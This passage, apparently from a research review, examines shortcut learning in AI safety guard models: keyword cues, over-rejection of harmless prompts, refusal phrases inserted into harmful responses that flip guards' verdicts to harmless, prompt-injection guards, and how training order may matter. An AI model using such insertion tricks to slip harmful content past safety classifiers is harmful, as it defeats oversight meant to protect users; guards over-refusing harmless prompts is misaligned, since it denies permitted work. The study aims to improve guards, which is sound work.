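| WildGuardTest | 17.5 | 27.6 | 92.6 | 85.1 |
| OR-Bench | 14.6 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 99.2 |
| ToxicChat | 10.7 | 23.8 | 57.4 | 91.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3 | 26.3 | 58.2 | 95.8 |
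| JailbreakBench | 3.7 | 31.2 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

WildGuard's precision was highest on XSTest, where the harmless prompts use words in similar proportions to the training data. It was at least 29 points lower on four of the other five sets. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that WildGuard wrongly rejects harmless prompts when their keywords differ from those it was trained on.

The table supports this only in part. The harmless prompts in WildGuardTest and OR-Bench have similar proportions of both kinds of word, but precision is 92.6% on WildGuardTest and 39.9% on OR-Bench, so something else must explain most of the difference. Precision also depends on the share of test prompts that are harmful, and OR-Bench is a test of excessive refusal. Five of the six guards in the study had their lowest precision on it.

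The harmful prompts in XSTest are an even clearer exception. On average, 36.2% of their words are safe-associated and 13.5% are harmful-associated, roughly the reverse of harmful prompts in the training data. A guard that only counted keywords would miss most of them, yet WildGuard caught 91.5%. It therefore seems to use keywords but also to detect intent fairly well.

#### Subtracting the keywords' influence

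Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from the finished guard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted part of the score for the shuffled text:

adjusted score = score − α · λ · score of the shuffled prompt

The factor λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are associated with a given label, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.8 for harmful-associated words, average precision over the six test sets rose from 69.2% to 73.9%, while recall fell from 93.6% to 89.1%. Correcting for safe-associated words instead raised recall by 1.2 points and lowered precision by 3.1.

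The correction removes both wrong and right verdicts that came from keywords, and it doesn't help the guard understand intent. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict would produce a similar trade-off. The correction may also subtract some legitimate evidence, because a prompt's words still reveal its topic after shuffling. Tasawong and colleagues therefore recommend more varied training data and training methods that make the guard learn intent.

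### Words that are common in attacks

Guards against prompt injection have a similar problem. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into a model's input to override the developer's. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such guards on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. One of them, Lakera Guard, rejected 58.5% of these prompts but only 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

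This comparison exaggerates the effect of the words because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. A better test removes the words from the same 113 prompts.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts rejected (%) | With attack words (%) | Same prompts, words removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
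| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Removing the suspicious words made a large difference for ProtectAI v2, which suggests a keyword shortcut. It made almost no difference for Deepset, which rejects most harmless prompts anyway. A high false-alarm rate on prompts with suspicious words is therefore weak evidence of a keyword shortcut unless the same prompts are also tested without those words.

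Li and colleagues found a different shortcut, based on position, in language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. They put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. One fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Attacks often come late in the prompt in the training data, so the model could learn to treat later text as an attack.

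### Refusal language

Guards that judge responses can learn a shortcut from how developers collect training examples. Developers often get harmless responses from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful ones from models without safety training, so refusals appear almost only among the harmless examples.

Feng and colleagues audited two training sets for a link between refusals and the label "harmless". WildGuardMix, the training set of WildGuard, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, the training set of the GuardReasoner family of guards, 114 of 19,750 refusals (about 0.6%) are labeled "harmful". Refusals are usually harmless, so a refusal is an informative cue. But a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content, and then the content should decide the label.

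The researchers then ran their insertion test on 282 harmful responses, using both refusal language and control text. The table shows the percentage of all 282 responses for which at least one of three insertions changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal language | Control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
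| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The figure for WildGuard understates the problem. The guard initially caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses, so refusal language reversed more than half of those correct verdicts. Fragments of a refusal had a weaker effect than a complete one, which suggests that the guard reacts to the phrase's meaning and not just to a single word.

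The two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it reacted hardly more to refusal language than to control text. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic harmless responses, many of which explain the possible harm, offer other help or change the subject. These are not minority examples, since none of them combines a refusal with harmful content, but they could still help by reducing gradient starvation. A guard can't recognise such responses as harmless by a standard refusal phrase, so they keep producing gradients for other features during training.

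#### Data, order and other differences between the guards

WildGuardMix has no minority examples for this cue among its responses to harmful prompts, so there are no exceptions to present early or late, and none of these examples contradict the shortcut. Order could still matter if a developer trained first on the other 10,635 responses, which contain no refusal. Most but not all of them are harmful, so the guard could learn to judge content before the cue appears. Feng and colleagues did not test this.

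Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the guards differ in base model, size and training method, and only some write out their reasoning before the verdict. Size clearly matters, since in the three families with a small and a large version, refusal language changed the small version's verdicts more often, by 6 to 7.5 percentage points on average. Both GuardReasoner models were trained on GR-Train, so models trained on the same data can rely on shortcuts to different degrees.

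The base model or the training method might explain the contrast in the table. Size probably doesn't, since the smaller of the two Nemotron guards has only 4 billion parameters and was the least affected of all the guards. A controlled test would fine-tune one base model twice, once on WildGuardMix and once on a version of it in which some refusals come with harmful content and are labeled "harmful".

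#### Repair by masking

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They kept the weights fixed and trained an on/off switch for each attention head and neuron (two kinds of transformer component). The training aimed for the components left on to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, and for the components switched off to reproduce the mistaken ones by themselves. A penalty limited how many components were switched off. The researchers then permanently deleted the switched-off components.

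Across seven guards, this reduced the average share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.3 points on unaltered responses. The repair also worked on two other test sets, although the training examples for the switches came from WildGuardMix. It worked less well for the GuardReasoner models, which still changed 11.7% and 8.5% of their verdicts.

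The repair adds no new knowledge to a guard, so the components that remain must already have been able to recognise most of the harmful content. The shortcut had overridden this ability. Gradient starvation may have slowed the guard in learning it, but can't have prevented the guard from doing so.

However, deleting the wrong components can badly damage a guard model. When the method could switch off only neurons in WildGuard, refusal language no longer changed any verdicts, but the F1 score fell from 75.9% to 41.6%. The method also needs examples of the shortcut, so developers have to know about the shortcut first.

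### Testing on unseen datasets

A developer can estimate how much performance a classifier loses overall under distribution shift without knowing which shortcuts it has learned. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections and harmless text such as office emails.

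The classifier was a linear probe, a logistic regression on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin first tested it by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains the classifier on all datasets except one and tests it on the one left out.

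The probe's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. It therefore ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about 1 of 250 pairs in cross-validation and about 1 of 11 on unseen datasets. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The results behind the average vary widely. At the usual threshold, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts, though both datasets consist of harmful requests. On one dataset of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other examples from the same source and 69.1% when it had not.

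A classifier could use dataset identity as a shortcut. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises one of these datasets can predict the label. The source is also easy to recognise, since another logistic regression identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

#### Features that depend on one dataset

To find such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. The measure of a feature's stability is its retention:

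retention = smallest value of (weight without dataset i / weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier and 0.3 after one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.15. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

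Some of these features may be genuine signs of an attack. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password, and this dataset is almost the only source of such attacks in the collection. A feature that detects requests for a password would lose most of its weight without this dataset, even though it correctly detects an attack.

Removing all 14 Llama shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the drop on unseen data. Part of the drop may come from attacks unlike any in the training data.

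#### Fixes that failed

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, none of which closed the gap:

- Training the classifier so that its internal features no longer reveal the dataset changed accuracy on unseen datasets by +0.4 points, with unstable results from run to run.
- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset changed it by −1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another.
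- Three ways of reweighting the examples changed it by between −1.0 and −0.5 points.
- Balancing the classes made no difference.
- Setting the shortcut features to zero in Gemma-3-27B changed it by +0.7 points.

Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the loss from removing the dataset directions probably depends on what those directions encode. They apparently also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. Keywords posed a similar problem, since removing the cue also removed evidence that the guard needed.

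Changing how the probe reads the language model helped more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. On unseen datasets, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model, which already did very well. For Llama and Gemma, an instruction with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as one with "malicious" and "benign". The examples and their labels stayed the same, so the gain came from a representation that makes the classes easier for a linear classifier to separate.

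### Shortcuts without an order of examples

Fomin's main classifier also shows that a classifier can learn a shortcut without any effect from training order. It is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so its loss is convex, and the optimiser uses all the examples to compute each step. Shuffling the data would therefore give the same classifier. Any reliance on dataset-specific features must come from the data, the penalty and the language model's activations.

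A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common, and a classifier has two features. The keyword points to the right label 90% of the time. The other feature is an imperfect reading of intent, which is right 85% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. The weights that minimise the logistic loss are then:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

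where p is how often the feature is right. The keyword gets a weight of 2.2 and intent a weight of 1.7, so the keyword decides whenever they disagree. If the keyword later becomes uninformative, accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, even though intent alone would still give 85%.

Better data or a better representation would change these weights, but a different training order would not. If the keyword were right only half the time in the training data, its weight would be 0. If the language model represented intent well enough for the intent feature to be right 97% of the time, that feature's weight would be 3.5, and it would decide every case.

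Finding a shortcut in a finished guard model is not evidence that its developers trained it in a bad order. Only a comparison of different training orders on the same data could show whether the order was at fault.

Training order may still strengthen or weaken a shortcut that the data encourage, because a fine-tuned guard has a non-convex loss and usually trains for only a few passes. The order of pretraining data for the language model under Fomin's probe may also have influenced how easily the probe could read each feature.

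A developer could use a probe of this kind as a baseline by training a logistic regression on the base model's activations for the guard's training examples, then running the counterfactual test for "weapon" on both the probe and the fine-tuned guard. The probe's reliance on the word would give a rough estimate of how strong a shortcut the data and the pretrained representation produce regardless of example order. If the guard relied on the word much more, fine-tuning must have strengthened the shortcut, and example order would be one possible cause.

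## What has been tested in the staged training of safety models

Developers often train guard models in several stages, but no published study appears to have trained a guard model on the same examples in different orders and then measured its reliance on a shortcut. The closest experiment changed both the order and the mixture of the data at once. Most of the other evidence comes from models that generate text rather than guard models.

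### Where order enters a guard's training

Every guard inherits the effects of the order in which its base model was trained. Some guards then have only one more training stage. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a multi-stage pipeline in which the extra stages only improve the labels. The Qwen team split the training data in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half, and used them to label the other half. They labelled examples "controversial" when the two models disagreed. They then removed labelling errors through another round of cross-labelling, with a larger model as teacher, and trained the final guard on the cleaned data with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

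GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, was trained in two separate stages. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned language models for three passes on about 127,000 examples, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. The guard then answered each training example several times. For the second stage, they kept the examples it got right only some of the time and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

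This selection probably misses many of the minority examples that matter most. If a guard always follows a shortcut, it gets a minority example wrong every time, so the example doesn't qualify. A minority example that the guard has memorised doesn't qualify either. Liu and colleagues partly compensate by adding examples on which guards trained on smaller subsets of the data disagreed.

The second stage also trains the model much less than the first. For the guard with 8 billion parameters, it has about 120 steps, compared with about 1,000 in the first stage, and its peak learning rate is a tenth as high, so its total step size is little more than 1% of the first stage's. The second stage raised the average F1 score by 0.7 to 1.0 points across the three model sizes, although the smallest guard got 1.4 points worse at recognising harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues did not try the same data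 in another order. When Feng and colleagues inserted refusal phrases, GuardReasoner models that had completed both stages changed their verdicts, so the second stage had not removed that shortcut.

Other guards are trained with reinforcement learning in a later stage, which makes the model more likely to write answers that earn a high reward. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes one pass of supervised fine-tuning over 80,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on 11,000 from the same mixture. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) uses separate data for the two stages, and reports that heavy supervised fine-tuning made its guard too prone to label harmless inputs as harmful. When the harmless examples in the second stage resembled those in the first, the guard earned nearly perfect rewards in training but got worse at recognising harmless test inputs. A second stage therefore may not correct a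 guard's mistakes if its data are too similar to the first stage's.

*ProGuard* (2025), a paper on a guard for text and images, compares reinforcement learning from three starting points: a plain base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and a model already trained to reason. None was best across all five tasks. Earlier training left a clearer difference in reasoning length than in accuracy. The guard that started from supervised fine-tuning wrote 114 tokens of reasoning on average, and the one built on the reasoning model wrote 66. The three guards had seen different data, so this difference is not an effect of order alone.

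Supervised fine-tuning is still the first stage in recent guards such as *AdaGuard* (2026). The pipeline in *DT-Guard* (2026) also trains on hard cases and ends with DPO. Later stages in such pipelines change the training objective and data as well as the order, so comparing a guard before and after a stage can't isolate the effect of order.

### Updates after release

Training order can also matter when developers update a guard to handle new attacks. They can avoid most of its effects by retraining from the base model each time. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that the company Sangfor updated six times between April and June 2026. For each update, Sangfor trained a fresh copy of the base model on all the data kept so far, so the order in which threats appeared could not directly affect the weights.

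A guard's shortcut could affect which examples were used to train its successor. For each new threat, a system of language models generated about 4,000 examples, and the current guard classified them. The system kept every example that the guard got wrong or was unsure about, but only some of the others.

The guard did better when its training data included some easy examples. On requests for help with gambling, it reached an F1 score of 98.6 with the usual selection and 90.1 with the difficult examples alone. The difficult set was smaller (2,080 examples, compared with 2,740), but training on the full set of 4,000 did no better than the usual selection, so size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues had similarly found that BERT did badly when trained only on forgettable examples.

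Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, instead kept updating the same guard, a small model based on GPT-2, on ten types of disguised harmful prompt, one type at a time. With no early stopping, the guard caught every test prompt of each type. However, they tested each type right after its own update, so the result does not show whether the guard later forgot that type. They also trained on the types in only one order.

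All the update prompts were unsafe, so the updates gave the guard no examples of harmless prompts in unusual formats. A guard that labelled everything unsafe would also have caught every attack. In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues checked performance on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. The guard's F1 score was 0.85 when the updates trained only a small set of added weights, and 0.80 when they changed all the weights. If "unsafe" is the positive class, labelling every prompt unsafe also gives an F1 of about 0.80, so the lower score could mean that the guard had almost stopped recognising safe prompts.

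Ming and colleagues avoided this problem by putting harmless requests into the same disguises as harmful ones. They also generated harmless requests about each new harmful topic. The minority examples therefore entered training at the same time as the new cue.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) takes a third approach. It trains a separate model for each new threat and leaves the existing models unchanged, on the grounds that updating one shared guard model makes it worse at detecting older kinds of harm.

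### A curriculum of rubrics

Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, come closest to testing a training order in a safety classifier. They trained a judge to label responses as safe or unsafe according to a rubric (a written list of criteria), and wanted its verdicts to stay the same when the rubric was worded differently.

The judge was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The training data included about 28,000 examples with fixed rubrics and about 27,000 with varied rubrics, which GPT-4.1 had written for individual examples. Under the curriculum, the judge trained only on fixed rubrics for the first two of ten epochs. The share of varied rubrics then rose by 10 percentage points per epoch, to 80% in the last. One comparison model trained only on fixed rubrics, and another trained on a mix of both kinds.

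The test used 520 responses from a financial setting, each judged under three rubrics. The table shows accuracy in percent and the gap between the best and worst rubrics in percentage points.

| Training | General rubric | Policy rubric | Financial rubric | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics only | 93.16 | 91.72 | 92.37 | 1.44 |
| Both kinds, mixed | 92.84 | 89.84 | 89.24 | 3.60 |
| Curriculum | 94.23 | 94.12 | 94.88 | 0.76 |

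The curriculum did best on every measure, and plain mixing did worse than training without the varied rubrics. Lim and colleagues conclude that the timing and proportion of the varied rubrics matter.

The experiment can't separate the effect of training order from the effect of the share of varied rubrics. Varied rubrics make up about 49% of the mixed data but average only 36% over the curriculum's ten epochs. Mixing hurt performance, so a smaller share might have hurt less in any order. The curriculum also beat training on fixed rubrics alone, which the smaller share could explain only if a moderate share of varied rubrics helps and a larger one harms. Training a judge on a shuffled mixture with 36% varied rubrics would test whether the share explains the results. A reversed curriculum would show whether it matters that the fixed rubrics come first.

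The differences in range are also small. Each of the 520 responses is worth 0.19 points, so a range of 0.76 is about four responses and a range of 1.44 is seven or eight. The paper describes its main results as coming from a single training run, although some of the accuracies, such as 93.16%, don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers. The two-point gain in average accuracy is more convincing. The curriculum model's accuracy under the financial rubric had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points across three seeds, but there is no such figure for the other two models.

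A judge can be stable across rubrics and still rely on shortcuts. For example, a judge that treats any response with a warning label as safe could make the same mistake under all three rubrics and have a range of zero. Lim and colleagues examined 46 responses that their judge got right and at least two of four untuned models got wrong. Many of these responses gave harmful help along with a disclaimer. But this selection leaves out every case the judge got wrong, and the analysis doesn't compare the curriculum with the other two kinds of training.

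The varied rubrics may also contain a shortcut. GPT-4.1 was given the correct label and wrote each rubric to justify it, and a filter then removed rubrics that led to a different verdict. The wording of a rubric could therefore reveal the label, and the judge could learn to rely more on the rubric and less on the response. This would not help on the test, where every response comes with the same three rubrics. Lim and colleagues attribute the damage from mixing to noise in the generated rubrics, but a leaked label could cause the same damage. If it did, starting with fixed rubrics might have helped because the judge learned to use the response before the cue appeared. One could check for a leak by giving the judge varied rubrics without the responses and testing whether it still predicts the labels better than chance.

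### Evidence from models that write text

Some studies of training order use models that answer requests. For these models, safety means refusing or answering carefully, so the results apply only indirectly to safety classifiers.

#### Preference training from easy to hard

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested curricula for DPO on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models were versions without their original refusal behaviour, and they learned from pairs of safe and unsafe responses. To score difficulty, the researchers compared each model's own answer with both responses:

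margin = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

Pairs with a high margin count as easy. The method, Staged-Competence, divides the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, it starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. DPO normally penalizes a model for moving far from a reference model, which is a fixed copy of its starting weights. Staged-Competence replaces the reference model with the current model after each stage, which lets the model move further overall.

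The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to harmful prompts from outside the training data, averaged over three models and three benchmarks.

| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO, shuffled | 23.5 |
| Sorted from easy to hard | 19.3 |
| Three stages with a new reference model each time | 19.1 |
| Growing pool of pairs, one stage | 13.9 |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9 |

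Sorting alone comes closest to changing only the order, and it accounts for 4.2 of the 13.6 points the full method gained. The growing pool had a larger effect, but like other cumulative schedules, it also changes the mixture.

The effect of sorting is clearest for the Llama model, whose rate on one benchmark fell from 15.6% to 8.5% with little variation between seeds. For the Qwen model, results from standard DPO varied so much across the three seeds that the improvement could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues did not train on the hardest pairs first, so their results don't show whether the easy-to-hard direction matters.

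The full method raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data by only 1.1 to 2.7 points, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed most of the benefit. But the benchmarks measure harmful answers, not the cues behind them, so the better models may still rely on shortcuts.

#### Safety data during pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The models saw only safe text until the safety data was introduced. This data included harmful web text that a language model had rewritten with explanations of the danger, and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some runs, a special tag also marked harmful text.

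With ordinary text generation, the models that began receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of training were usually the safest. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. But when the researchers used the tag to filter out dangerous continuations as the model wrote, including safety data from the beginning worked best.

An earlier start also means more safety data, since a model that starts at 20% gets twice as many tokens from the new mixture as one that starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That rules out a simple "more is better" explanation, though a moderate amount might still work best wherever it comes in training. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, one could give a model the same amount of safety data early and then return to safe text.

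Linear probes on the models' representations separated safe from harmful text more accurately when the safety data came earlier in training, particularly when the data included the tag. A guard built on such a model might recognise harmful content more easily and depend less on keywords, but nobody seems to have tried this.

#### Fine-tuning on safety first or last

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on one safety or bias task and one general task, in both orders, with 2,261 examples per task and three seeds. Across nine pairs of tasks, accuracy on the safety or bias task fell by an average of 17.9 points when the general task came second. In the opposite order, accuracy on the general task fell by 3.8 points.

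One safety task was to label statements about demographic groups as toxic or not, which makes the model a simple safety classifier. The table shows the model's final accuracy on this task in percent.

| Other task | Toxicity task last | Toxicity task first |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.8 | 84.3 |
| Common-sense questions with five choices | 90.4 | 87.2 |
| Common-sense questions with yes-or-no answers | 91.0 | 53.1 |

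In the last row, training on the other task afterwards left the classifier doing little better than guessing. In all three cases, performance fell most on statements about Muslims, by up to 10 points more than the average. An update on unrelated data could make a guard less reliable for some groups than for others.

This is an effect of training order, since both orders used the same data. But it is a loss of accuracy on an earlier task, and doesn't show which cues the classifier used. A third stage with only 5% of the original safety data, about 110 examples, restored performance almost to its earlier level. Ung and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate on the second task caused more forgetting.

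### An experiment that would isolate order

The missing experiment needs a cue with no connection to harm, so that changing it never changes the correct label. Each request could end with "Sent from the north office" or "Sent from the south office". The experimenter would then prepare three sets of 10,000 labelled requests:

- **Biased set.** "North" goes with the harmful label and "south" with the harmless label in 95% of the requests.
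- **Balanced set.** The office matches the label in this way only half the time.
- **Final set.** In one version, no request mentions an office. In the other, the office appears but is again uninformative.

One group of guards would train on the biased set and then the balanced set (shortcut-first), another on the balanced set and then the biased set (balanced-first), and a third on the two shuffled together. All the guards would then train on the same final set, because otherwise any difference between the groups might only reflect which data they saw last. This last stage would have two versions, one with the cue missing and one with the cue uninformative, because the two affect a learned shortcut differently. Each guard would go through both versions, starting each time from a saved copy.

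Every group should take the same number of steps, and the optimiser's running averages should carry over between stages. The learning rate should stay constant until the last stage, so that every group takes steps of the same size on the biased set. It can fall during the last stage, which is the same for every group.

#### Measuring the result

The main measure would be the counterfactual test, which swaps "north" and "south" in new requests. It should compare scores before they are converted to probabilities, because a probability near 0 or 1 can hide a large change in the score. Some of the requests should be disguised or borderline, since a leftover cue matters most in those cases. Accuracy on requests that don't mention an office would show whether one group had learned less overall.

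Three seeds would probably be too few. Suppose each seed gives one guard per group, and the difference between two groups has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. The 95% interval for the average difference would then extend about 7 points either way with three seeds and about 2 points with ten.

#### What the mechanisms predict

| If this dominates | After the first two sets | After long training with an uninformative cue |
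|---|---|---|
| The data, whatever their order | Equal reliance in all groups | Equally low reliance |
| Overwriting by later training | Most reliance in the balanced-first group | The difference disappears |
| Persistence of what the guard learned first | Most reliance in the shortcut-first group | Some of the difference remains |

Gradient starvation isn't in the table because its effect on the final result is less obvious. Suppose the two features in the classifier from the earlier sections have the same size, and the learning rate times the number of steps is 10 for each set. Examples that agree with the cue and examples that contradict it then each change only their own margin. The delays from starvation cancel out by the end, so the order makes no difference, and the cue adds about 0.5 to the score in all three groups.

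The cancellation fails if the cue is easier to use. When the cue's values are twice as large as the core feature's, the cue adds almost nothing to the score in the shortcut-first group, about 0.5 in the shuffled group, and about 1.2 in the balanced-first group. Starvation does offer some protection, since the cue would have added 2.1 if the classifier had trained on the biased set alone. But training on the balanced set second removes nearly all of the cue's influence, so this classifier still relies most on the cue when the biased data come second.

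If real shortcut-first guards still relied more on the office after the first two sets, this simple classifier could not explain the result, and the most likely reason would be path dependence in the deep network. A difference that lasted through a long final stage with an uninformative cue would be stronger evidence of path dependence. If all the groups came out equal, the experiment would be worth repeating with a less heavily pretrained base model, because strong pretraining may mask an effect of order.

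The training time should be manageable. Sangfor's guard took about six hours to fine-tune on eight GPUs with a training set several times as large, so ten seeds per group would probably take a few days on the same machine. A second round could use "weapon" as a more realistic cue. Its results would be harder to interpret, because the base model already associates the word with harm and replacing it can change the correct label.
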